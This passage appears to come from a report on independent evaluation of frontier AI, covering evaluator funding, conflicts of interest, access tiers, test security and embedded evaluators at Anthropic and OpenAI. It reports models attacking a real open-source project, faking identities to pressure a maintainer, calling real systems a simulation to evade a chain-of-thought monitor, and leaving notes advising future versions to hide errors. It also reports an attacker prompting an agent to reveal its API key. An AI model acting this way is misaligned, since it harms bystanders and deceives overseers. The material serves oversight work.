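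Auditors in Gujarat measured physical quantities against a legal limit. AI evaluators often have no agreed limit, and an evaluator can go easy on a developer by choosing a narrow test. A back-check that repeats the narrow test would produce the same result, so back-checkers should also assess whether the evaluator chose the right test. A second team could start cheaply by re-scoring a random sample of the saved transcripts and reviewing the test plan, neither of which requires renewed access to the model.

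Finally, Gujarat's regulator could punish factories for what the auditors found. That gave factories a reason to clean up once the reports became accurate. More honest reports on AI may have less effect where nobody has the power to act on them.

### Five ways to pay for an evaluation

METR gets most of its funding from donations. Its supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative run from TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts and individuals at the trading firm Jane Street. It refuses fees, so it didn't charge OpenAI for investigating the Hugging Face breach. Donations remove the developer's most direct means of pressure, but they give donors influence instead. A foundation that worries mainly about AI causing a catastrophe will tend to pay for tests of catastrophic risk, even if hospitals and schools need other tests more.

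In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it would pay Accenture to have specialists from Faculty, Accenture's AI business, test Anthropic's safeguards and assess whether its models behave in line with human values. According to CNBC, Anthropic justified the arrangement by saying the work was important and urgent, and acknowledged that there was no settled way to fund independent evaluators. It wants the money to come from pooled or government sources in the long run.

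Direct payment is quick, and it can bring large firms into a field that is short of staff. But Accenture and Anthropic also announced a partnership in December 2025 to help large organizations adopt Anthropic's Claude models. Accenture therefore has a commercial interest in customers trusting the models that Faculty is testing, which is uncomfortably similar to Arthur Andersen's position at Enron.

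Some evaluators defend fees on principle. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) explains that Apollo generally asks for a fair market price because it wants evaluation to become a well-established industry that pays people properly. Apollo refuses any fee that depends on the outcome. This rule is necessary, but it doesn't remove the $1.6 million problem, which comes from the prospect of another contract rather than from a bonus in the current one.

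**A pooled industry fund.** Koivula and Tlaie propose that leading developers pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. For companies that spend $19 billion to $100 billion, this is roughly $10 million to $50 million, similar to what large American companies pay their financial auditors. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. The Frontier Model Forum would bring the first members together and provide the initial money.

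Developers that fund evaluators could stop paying if they disliked the results. Kalkar and colleagues give the example of Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions about what people can post. Meta put an initial $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board, so it can't simply take that money back, but the board still relies on Meta to add more.

Their own proposal would therefore make contributions compulsory by law. They take the idea from the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees financial auditors and collects mandatory fees from companies. A fund administrator would assign evaluators and pay them as they reached agreed stages of the work. Evaluators would get no extra money for a favorable result or for finding more failures. Developers could object to an evaluator for a conflict of interest or lack of skill, but they couldn't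 pick a replacement. Part of the fund would pay for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto. The plan resembles the Gujarat rules, but most of the bodies it needs don't exist yet. Some of its authors work for AI evaluation companies, which could gain from a compulsory fund.

**Public money.** Governments fund their own institutes and also pay outside evaluators. METR has a small contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing the risk that people lose control of AI, and UK AISI also funds METR. Public money makes an evaluator less dependent on developers but exposes it to political pressure, as when the White House stopped CAISI from publishing assessments.

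Governments can share the cost of evaluation with industry. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, gets money from the US Environmental Protection Agency and vehicle manufacturers. Committees that are independent of the sponsors, and of each other, oversee and review its research.

A for-profit evaluator such as Vals AI can sell its benchmark results to companies that buy AI. These companies lose money if the results are wrong, which gives the evaluator a good reason to be accurate. The incentive is weaker if it also sells to the developers it ranks, so a buyer should ask how much of the evaluator's revenue comes from those developers. Commercial sales are also unlikely to pay for tests of risks that mostly affect people other than the buyer, such as a model's ability to help make a weapon.

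An evaluator's independence seems to depend more on whether the developer can choose the evaluator than on whether the developer pays. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order an outside review of a financial firm and appoint the reviewer itself, although the firm pays. American drug companies also pay fees that help fund the government's review of their products, but they can't take a rejected drug to a different regulator.

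### Money and staff

Evaluators had much more money in 2026 than two years earlier. METR's $71 million in commitments is more than five times what it received in all of 2024. Vals AI grew from eight employees to about 30 during the year and announced a $40 million funding round in August. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $22.7 million gift in October from the foundation Coefficient Giving. At its launch in January, AVERI had raised $7.5 million toward a goal of $13 million, enough for 14 staff, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*.

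These organizations are still tiny compared with the developers, which have raised tens of billions of dollars and employ thousands of people. In defending METR's refusal of fees, its founder says hiring is expensive because the organization needs people who understand the latest safety research, and many of them could work at a leading developer instead (Barnes, *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*).

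Large financial reserves make an evaluator more independent in that it can survive losing a client or free use of models. But it still can't buy access to an unreleased model if the developer doesn't want to provide it.

### FrontierMath and undisclosed funding

Readers can allow for a conflict of interest only if they know about it. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, released FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. It kept most of the problems secret so that developers couldn't train models on them. On December 20 OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25% of the problems, whereas earlier models had solved less than 2%.

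Epoch AI did not disclose that OpenAI had funded its FrontierMath benchmark until around the time OpenAI announced o3. Epoch AI said its contract had prevented it from doing so earlier. In January 2025 critics pointed out that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about the funding. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. It had agreed not to train on the problems, but only verbally.

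People mistook the score for a result on an independent, secret test, when OpenAI had paid for the test and could see most of the answers. This doesn't show that OpenAI cheated. Epoch AI's staff acknowledged that they should have pushed harder for the right to tell contributors about this arrangement.

Epoch AI then published an account of who owned the problems and who could see them. It set aside 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI wouldn't receive, and it promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access from the start. In April 2025 it also tested the public version of o3 and got a score of about 10%, which gave readers a figure that didn't come from the developer. The lower score isn't evidence of cheating either, because the model, the set of problems and the computing power all differed from those in OpenAI's December test.

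Epoch AI's website now lists donations of $70,000 or more. This is useful, but a list of donations might not have revealed the FrontierMath arrangement, because OpenAI was paying for a commissioned product. Evaluators should disclose contracts, free services and ownership of the test as well as donations.

### AEF-1 as a checklist

The AI Evaluator Forum's standard AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, dates from December 2025. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard's requirements for access, resources, control over the analysis and transparency. Bak-Coleman discusses its rules on conflicts of interest. The table lists these conditions, each with a question that someone commissioning or reading an evaluation could ask.

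| AEF-1 condition | What it involves | Question to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Technical access | At least open-ended queries to the model, and ideally access to its internals | Did the evaluator have enough access to support its conclusion? |
| Computing power | Enough to repeat tests and explore unexpected results | Who supplied it, and could they withdraw it? |
| Time | Enough for a thorough assessment | When did testing start, and did the model change afterward? |
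| Control over the analysis | The evaluator decides the scope, the methods and how to present the results | Could the developer block a test or change a conclusion? |
| Transparent methods | The evaluator explains how it did the work | Does the report also describe what the evaluator couldn't test? |
| Conflicts of interest | A check on employment, and disclosure of ownership by the developer's competitors | Which financial and personal ties does the disclosure leave out? |

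The last row needs the most additional work. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that the standard is too lenient about family and friends. AEF-1 requires an evaluator to disclose that a competitor owns part of it, but doesn't expressly forbid a competitor from controlling the evaluator. Someone arranging an evaluation can fix most of these gaps by asking for a fuller declaration. But Bak-Coleman also points out that a developer can use future access as leverage, and no declaration can solve that while developers decide who gets access.

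Bak-Coleman also objects that donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Some stakes are public. METR's supporters include Schmidt Sciences and donors advised by the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Eric Schmidt, who co-founded Schmidt Sciences, and Jaan Tallinn, the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, both invested in Anthropic in 2021. These investments don't show that METR has been lenient with Anthropic, but readers of its reviews of the company could reasonably want to know about them.

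The Forum, which wrote the standard, is a group of 12 evaluation and research organizations. Its chair, Conrad Stosz, works for one of them, Transluce. In an earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), Bak-Coleman argues that many members have close ties to the AI industry through their donors and staff. Adan and colleagues warn that standards drafted mainly by well-equipped organizations may not suit evaluators with fewer resources. In the African evaluation projects they studied, local researchers often designed tests but depended on others for the computing power or model access to run them.

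These are good reasons to have outsiders revise AEF-1, but not to ignore it. Evaluators have an interest in rules they can easily meet, but also in demanding time, access and editorial control from developers, and readers benefit when evaluators have all three.

The AI Evaluator Forum asked for more in September 2026, when developers began promising to take in embedded evaluators. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the Forum's open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators that no frontier developer owns or governs and that have no other significant commercial business with these companies. Accenture's partnership with Anthropic appears to conflict with the rule on other business. The Forum also asks developers to bring in several organizations and let them explain where they disagree, which would make one lenient evaluator easier to notice.

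Evaluators' own policies are stricter than AEF-1 in some places, but they differ from one another:

- METR refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, or made at their direction. It promises to disclose in its reports any conflicts that it couldn't remove.
- Apollo Research accepts fees from the companies it tests but refuses other grants or investments from them. It keeps anyone with a financial interest in a company off the evaluation of that company.
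- AVERI has accepted donations from employees of leading AI companies. Brundage described them as people who "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability.

METR's rule is easier to trust because it doesn't require anyone to judge a donor's motives. Brundage may well be right about the donors' motives, but employees often own shares in their companies, and an outsider can't check why they gave.

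*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests another safeguard, which is to change evaluators over repeated engagements so that they don't become too familiar with the company. Koivula and Tlaie also favor rotation, which Britain requires for the auditors of listed companies. Rotation would be difficult in AI, because each new team has to learn how the developer's systems work and there are few teams to choose from. A compromise would be to keep the same organization for several years but change the person who leads the work, and have a second evaluator check part of it.

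Some of these protections are starting to appear in contracts. For example, OpenAI's agreements with its embedded assessors include conflict-of-interest and cooling-off terms. Licensing could go further by letting a government remove persistently lenient evaluators. For now, a buyer who wants an independent evaluation should ask how much income the evaluator gets from the developer and what share of its total revenue that is. The buyer should also ask about any free services, staff shareholdings and job discussions, who chose the evaluator, and whether the developer had turned down anyone else.

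## Agreeing what the evaluator may see and keeping the test secure

Before testing starts, a developer and an outside evaluator have to agree what the evaluator may see and how it will protect that information. Deeper access usually leads to better findings, but it also gives the evaluator more information that it could leak or lose.

### Kinds of access

An evaluator with the least access uses the same product as everyone else, so it can test what customers get, including how well the safeguards work. But when the model fails at a dangerous task, the evaluator can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or a filter stopped it. It also can't warn anyone before release. According to Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, UK AISI lost that chance with Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, when Anthropic declined to let it test the model before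 release.

A programming interface, or API, lets the evaluator's software send questions directly to the model. The evaluator can run and repeat thousands of tests, before release if the developer agrees. This is called black-box access, because the evaluator sees what goes in and what comes out but nothing in between. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) warns that no number of questions can cover everything a user might type. For example, a model may have a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only in response to a particular trigger, and an evaluator who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to find it. Black-box tests can therefore show that a model has a dangerous ability, but they are much weaker evidence that it doesn't.

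Developers can remove safeguards by switching off the filters that check questions and answers, or by supplying a version of the model that wasn't trained to refuse. Testing without safeguards shows more of what the model can do, as in the Zero Energy test, but not how safe the released product is. Evaluators who want to judge the safeguards therefore need the protected version too. Anthropic found that government testers discovered more sophisticated vulnerabilities when it gave them deeper access, including to prototypes of safeguards it hadn't launched yet.

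Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This raw chain of thought can help an evaluator distinguish a refusal from a lack of ability, and it sometimes reveals a plan to deceive, but it doesn't prove what the model believed. In one of the hacking incidents Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic initially concluded that the model had attacked real systems because it thought they were part of the exercise. It then re-ran the model from points partway through the test, with added clues that the surroundings were real. The model usually continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also found that an AI monitor reading the chain of thought would have missed the incident, because it would have accepted the model's claim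 that nothing was real.

Access to a model's internals lets evaluators study the calculations behind its answers. Even partial access can save a lot of work. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who sees only the answers needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. With access to the probability of each token (a word or part of a word), the evaluator can calculate how likely that answer is by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. This is harder if the model reasons at length first, because the answer's probability then depends on the reasoning.

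With deeper access, evaluators can also retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities, or look for internal signs of deception. These signs are hard to interpret, and in the Mythos 5 case they were only weak evidence that the model's statements differed from its internal state.

Training data and company documents help evaluators check the developer's claims. Evaluators can use them to find out whether test questions leaked into the training data, whether internal tests gave conflicting results and which employees can get around the safeguards. But documents can't replace testing the model, and the developer may leave some out. A simpler alternative is a signed statement from the developer. For example, OpenAI once attested to METR that its internal results didn't contradict METR's findings. This gave METR some assurance, but METR had to trust that the statement was true.

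### Three levels, and what evaluators get

Charnock and colleagues combine access to the model, information about it and testing time into three access levels. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Black-box API, versions from different stages of training, version trained without refusals, raw chain of thought, control over whether filters are on | Retraining on the evaluator's own data, control over how the model picks words, token probabilities, filter responses | Full view of the internals, retraining toward a goal the evaluator sets, direct access to the filters |
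| Information | Topics in the training data, system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), list of safeguards and how well they perform, brief statements about internal tests | Detailed settings, description of internal testing methods | Detailed breakdown of training data, full internal reports and transcripts, staff access rules |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
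| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, when the release depends on the results |

The levels are their interpretation of "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Under the code, 20 business days is suitable for most evaluations.

Evaluators often get much less. Charnock and colleagues, using information public in January 2026, found that outside evaluators typically had black-box access, limited information that they often couldn't verify, and days instead of weeks. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, so their testing fell short of even the lowest level. No developer appeared to have given any outside evaluator more than 20 business days or full access to the internals of a closed model. OpenAI and Anthropic did give the British and American institutes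 several versions of their safety filters, along with details of known weaknesses.

Private agreements may have gone further, and access improved during 2026. For a pilot study in February and March, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In November OpenAI agreed to let Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, analyze its models' internals. A team from Apollo Research will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

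A developer that can't give the evaluator four weeks can partly make up for it with deeper access, such as token probabilities, which reduce the number of tests needed. Extensive documentation is less useful to a team that has only a week to read it. During a long test, the developer may keep changing the model, in which case the evaluator should repeat some of its tests on the version the developer releases.

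The labels also vary between sources. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, use the same three levels but put raw chains of thought and system prompts in AL2, whereas Charnock and colleagues put both in AL1. Anthropic has its own three tiers, which cover both access and freedom to publish. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish, while only METR has the highest tier's employee-like access. A contract should therefore list each item the evaluator will get instead of just naming a level.

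### METR's specification

An access agreement is easier to enforce when it includes numbers. In October 2026 METR published a proposal for assessing whether AI agents might act against their developer's intentions. METR asked for transcripts of the agents' internal work, checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) and enough capacity to process about 400 million input tokens a minute. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that METR ideally also wanted the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

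Internal transcripts show what agents do in ordinary work, when they have less reason to suspect a test. Checkpoints help the evaluator find when in training a bad habit appeared.

The token figure is reasonable given the size of developers' records. When Anthropic searched for more incidents like those it had disclosed in July, it started with 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a simpler scan had flagged. If each of those 9.2 million contained 50,000 tokens, reading them at METR's rate would take about 19 hours. At a hundredth of that rate, it would take 80 days, longer than the eight weeks in METR's initial agreement to investigate those incidents.

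An evaluator that uses AI agents to read everything quickly still needs enough staff to check a sample by hand. The three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach spent six days at OpenAI and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' reports were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

An outside request can also lead a developer to check its own records more carefully. While assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic noticed that its first search had missed some transcripts and found a fourth incident in them.

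OpenAI agreed in November to give METR access for an assessment, but acknowledged that the scope would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed.

### The Access–Risk Matrix

Developers have good reason to worry about what happens to the things they share, because they can't take back a model once it has leaked. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model soon appeared on a public file-sharing network.

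Hurel and colleagues wrote their paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense think tank. They consulted 39 experts through three online workshops between October and December 2025 and individual consultations. The participants included people from AI developers, evaluators and government. Google supported the project and, as a developer, would benefit if outsiders saw access as dangerous, but the paper argues against blanket restrictions.

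The Access–Risk Matrix rates how much each kind of access contributes to each kind of harm. "High" means the access is a main route to the harm, which would be much harder to cause without it. "Medium" means the access makes the harm meaningfully easier to cause, and "low" means it contributes only indirectly. A dash means the combination is rated not applicable.

| Access to | Model theft | Rebuilding the model | Tampering | Jailbreaks | Weaponization | Accidental leaks | Stolen credentials | Access after the test ends |
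|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Medium | Low | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Internals, read-only | High | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Internals, with power to change them | Medium | – | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Settings | – | – | Low | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
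| Test data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Connected tools and software | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |

Hurel and colleagues consider the ability to change a model's internals the riskiest kind of access, because someone could use it to weaken the safeguards or plant a backdoor. A developer can avoid much of this risk by hosting a separate copy for the evaluator on its own servers and deleting that copy afterward.

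The ratings are expert judgments that don't measure how likely a harm is or how much risk an evaluator adds. For example, asking questions is rated "high" for jailbreaks, but every customer can already do that.

A theft at METR suggests that at least one of the blank cells should have a rating. An attacker found an AI agent that METR was running and told it to reveal its API key. METR (2026) reported that the attacker then used about $600,000 worth of credits on public models over three weeks. METR didn't notice, partly because its own tests often use huge numbers of tokens and produce strange errors. The agent's surrounding software held the credentials, but the matrix has no rating for stolen credentials in that row. Hurel and colleagues list this risk for the same kind of access elsewhere in the paper.

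They recommend technical, procedural and contractual protections:

- To prevent theft, the developer can keep the model in a secure environment from which nobody can export it. Both sides should review the records of each session, and the contract should require the evaluator to destroy its data.
- To protect credentials, they recommend hardware security keys, the minimum necessary permissions and a check of the evaluator's security before it gets access. Credentials should expire automatically when the work ends.
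- To limit jailbreaks and misuse, testers should have a fixed period of access and agree how to disclose what they find. The contract can require them to report dangerous capabilities to the developer within a set number of hours.

Hurel and colleagues make the developer responsible for all the technical controls. But the METR theft happened on the evaluator's own system, so evaluators need controls too. They should keep credentials where their agents can't read them and set spending alerts that account for evaluators' unusually heavy use.

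Evaluators also have secrets to protect. If their questions pass through the developer's servers, the contract should state who can read them and forbid the developer from training on them. Researchers are working on tools that would let each side keep its material private, but Charnock and colleagues think these tools need to become more efficient before they can work reliably at scale.

### When the test itself does harm

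UK AISI's test in July 2026 endangered uninvolved people. The institute ran seven models on two simulated networks to compare the networks. It gave the models internet access so they could download tools, and it turned off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs, 17 of them by Claude Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol.

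In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that several attempts nearly succeeded and that vigilant people had stopped them.

The behavior began on July 25, but the institute discovered it only on July 28, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour, then scanned about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behavior, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

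The institute accepted part of the blame. Some prompts wrongly implied that there was no legitimate solution, and nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. But in some runs the agent misbehaved even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly. In a further investigation published in October, AISI replayed the scenario and found that telling Mythos 5 its target was a real, unrelated person didn't make it attack less often. Yet when asked separately, the model often agreed that the attack would be harmful.

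Anthropic also blamed both the setup and the models for the summer's incidents, citing poor operational security, motivated reasoning and the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). In October the company called Mythos 5's conduct in the British test "a severe form of dishonesty."

Outside experts disagreed about how reasonable the test was. The programmer Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with internet access and no hacking filters attacked real targets. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research called the experiment "good science and reasonable practice" but thought purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said, "You just don't test without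 monitoring." The lack of monitoring is harder to defend than the internet access, which made the test more realistic.

Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models for several weeks, as Reuters reported. It then asked every organization that tests such models with reduced safeguards to follow these practices:

- Run the test in an isolated environment, by default with no internet access, and check the isolation before every evaluation. Keep API keys outside that environment.
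- Before the real test, have the model try to break out under close human supervision.
- Confirm that the task has a solution.
- State in the prompt which targets and actions the model may and may not use. Write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access."
- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic in real time, and end the run if it goes out of bounds.

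The wording of the prompt matters. In the incidents that Anthropic itself disclosed, the prompts stated that Claude had no internet access when it did. Clear limits help with some models. When Anthropic replayed one of those incidents with added clues that the attack was unauthorized, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead with it much less often. But the British replay suggests that warnings alone won't reliably stop a model like Mythos 5, so isolation and monitoring are more important.

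UK AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test and is adding real-time monitoring. For tests that need the internet, Anthropic says it will work with the evaluator to see whether they can reliably stop a model that goes beyond the test's limits.

These conditions are sensible, but they give the developer a reason to suspend testing. An access agreement should state what can trigger a pause, who decides that the problem is fixed, and whether the evaluator gets the lost time back.

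### Researchers who test without an invitation

Many researchers don't negotiate access but open an ordinary account, try to make the model misbehave and publish what they find. Developers' terms of service often prohibit this, so researchers risk losing their accounts or even being sued. Abuse detection systems can't easily distinguish a researcher testing whether a model will help build a weapon from someone who wants to build one.

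Hurel and colleagues cite a 2024 proposal by Shayne Longpre and others for a "safe harbor" to protect such researchers. Developers would promise not to sue people who test in good faith and disclose vulnerabilities responsibly. Developers would also protect them from account bans, for example by letting universities vouch for them or by offering a proper appeal.

A safe harbor could shield criminals who claim to be researchers, so its protection should depend on what people do. A researcher who reports a flaw privately and stays away from customers' data would qualify, while one who sells a working jailbreak wouldn't. Good faith isn't enough either, as UK AISI's test shows, because a developer can promise not to sue over attacks on its own model but can't waive the rights of an outside software project that the model attacks.

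Adoption has been uneven. After seeing a draft of the 2024 proposal, OpenAI extended its protection for security researchers to some research on model vulnerabilities and academic work on safety. In the United States, researchers asked for an exemption from the copyright rules against breaking digital locks. The Copyright Office recommended against it in October 2024, partly because it thought the main obstacles came from the platforms' control over accounts, which an exemption wouldn't change.

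Hurel and colleagues also recommend safe-harbor clauses, but in contracts with evaluators the developer has already invited. Researchers without a contract should check whether the developer's published policy covers tests of the model's behavior as well as ordinary security bugs, and ask for written permission if it doesn't.

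## Placing evaluators inside AI companies

Embedded evaluators, who usually work in an AI company's offices, can investigate questions that API testing doesn't answer. These include how the company trained a model, what its staff use the model for, and whether anyone would notice if the model misbehaved.

METR worked this way at Anthropic in March 2026, and again at OpenAI while investigating the Hugging Face breach. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to host embedded evaluators on an ongoing basis. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised outsiders "employee-like access". Both companies have since announced their terms, which differ considerably.

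### What outsiders can't test

Developers use their most capable models internally, often before releasing them. These models write code, run experiments and help train other models, sometimes with fewer restrictions than the versions customers get. The risk depends on the models, what the company lets them do and how closely it watches them.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the research institute GovAI, points out that if a developer built a copy of its internal systems for remote testers, they would struggle to verify that the copy matched the original. The copy would also go out of date quickly, because developers keep changing their models' tools and permissions. And outsiders who test only what a company is about to release never see the models it keeps for internal use.

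A model may start to behave badly partway through training. For example, OpenAI found that during training GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes that advised future versions of itself to hide errors from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If such behavior later stops, either the developer fixed it or the model learned to hide it, and the finished model can look the same in both cases. An evaluator needs the checkpoints and records from training to tell which happened.

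Training data can also change what a good result means. John Steidley of Palisade Research gives the example of a model that does well on a test of whether it resists being shut down. Only the training data and logs can show whether the developer trained it for that test, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*.

Embedding can also improve security. An evaluator in the developer's offices can use a company laptop in a locked room instead of credentials that work over the internet. But evaluators in an office also overhear things, and the developer can't make them forget what they heard. GovAI's researchers recommend limits on when evaluators can join a competitor. They argue that with strict enough limits, an evaluator could be less of a threat to trade secrets than an employee who is free to move to a rival.

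The legal risk is harder to remove. After a data breach at the bank Capital One, a US court ordered the company to hand over a report that its security consultant had written. A developer that lets evaluators document its failures may be creating evidence for a future lawsuit. As long as embedded evaluation is voluntary, only the companies that agree to it take on this risk.

### The seven design questions

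*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* sets out seven questions that a developer and an evaluator should settle before the work starts. They concern scope, information gathering, duration, timing, terms of engagement, disclosure and escalation.

GovAI's researchers recommend that evaluations cover at least how the developer monitors its internal AI agents, what restrictions it puts on them, and whether its models are aligned. The alignment work should include whether today's methods will still be effective on the more capable models expected over the next year. Evaluators could later check how well the company protects its model weights, or whether it keeps any promise to slow down development. A narrow scope makes the work manageable but lets a developer steer evaluators away from its worst problems, so the agreement should let them follow a worrying finding into areas outside the original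 plan.

Evaluators can gather information from systems, staff and documents, and they usually need all three. If a company's written policy requires someone to review every serious alert within an hour, the system's logs can show how long reviews really take, and the people on duty can explain any delays. The GovAI paper recommends that evaluators have the same access as employees doing similar work. The developer should grant requests for further access by default and explain any refusal.

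An assessment can last for a fixed period, until the evaluators have answered agreed questions, or indefinitely. A fixed period is easier to plan, but nobody knows in advance how long the work will take. The investigators of the Hugging Face breach planned two days at OpenAI and needed six. They had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to review, and their AI-assisted analysis used roughly $400,000 of API credits. GovAI's researchers prefer a continuous presence, because a developer's systems change so fast that findings soon go out of date. To keep long-serving evaluators independent, colleagues who don't work at the company should review their findings.

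If evaluators aren't there continuously, someone has to decide when they visit. A developer that picks the date may invite them when it expects good results. Fixed dates avoid this but give the company time to prepare. Visits after an incident or a major change are well timed, but the evaluators depend on the developer to tell them when one happens. Inspectors of food factories and nuclear sites make surprise visits, but these are hard to arrange when each visitor needs vetting and a company laptop. Evaluators who already work in the building can get much of the same benefit by choosing without warning which records to examine.

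The terms of engagement should cover access, the handling of sensitive information, conflicts of interest and legal protection, including a safe harbor for work within the agreed scope. They should also preserve any right evaluators have to report wrongdoing to the authorities.

GovAI's researchers recommend detailed public reports at least every three months. They say the evaluator should control the text, and the developer should be able to redact sensitive information but not embarrassing findings. The developer should then publish which recommendations it will follow and why it rejects the others.

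GovAI's researchers also discuss the option of an exit clause, which would let a developer block the findings as long as the public learned that an assessment had taken place. This might persuade reluctant companies to take part, but it would distort what readers see. Suppose evaluators complete ten assessments and find serious problems in four, and the developers block three of those four reports. Only one of the seven published reports would then describe serious problems, and readers would have to treat every missing report as probable bad news. The researchers conclude that developers should guarantee not to block publication.

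Finally, evaluators need someone to go to if the company ignores a serious problem. The GovAI paper proposes making a named senior employee accountable for the response and referring unresolved concerns to the board or another oversight body. In the most serious cases, evaluators should eventually be able to go to a government body, though developers may not agree to this while the arrangement is voluntary.

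### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on October 15, 2026. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk.

Customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of the models are off limits to the evaluators. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic worries about leaks of its architecture because evaluators may also work for other developers, but that it will generally try to share such details when the stakes justify it. This exception could matter a good deal because a change in architecture can affect how much of a model's reasoning people can read, which is one of the things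 an alignment evaluator most needs to know.

METR can publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic can't veto them. The company can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may state publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing what was removed. In return, the six METR staff work under binding agreements and don't share their work with other staff there, including those who work with Anthropic on different projects.

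Evaluators in the middle tier get less information than METR but, like METR, can publish without approval. SecureBio, which is in the lowest tier and needs permission to publish, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterward, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

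These terms came out of a negotiation. Earlier the same week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators published, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open. An evaluator that finds a developer's first offer too restrictive therefore has some reason to keep negotiating.

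### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations on November 16, 2026. Each has its own task:

- Apollo Research is placing six people inside the company for four months. They will assess whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would detect it.
- Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to review the tests that OpenAI uses to check its models' alignment after training.
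- METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. A broader assessment of monitoring depends on the two sides agreeing its scope.
- Goodfire will analyze models' internals during training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish findings.

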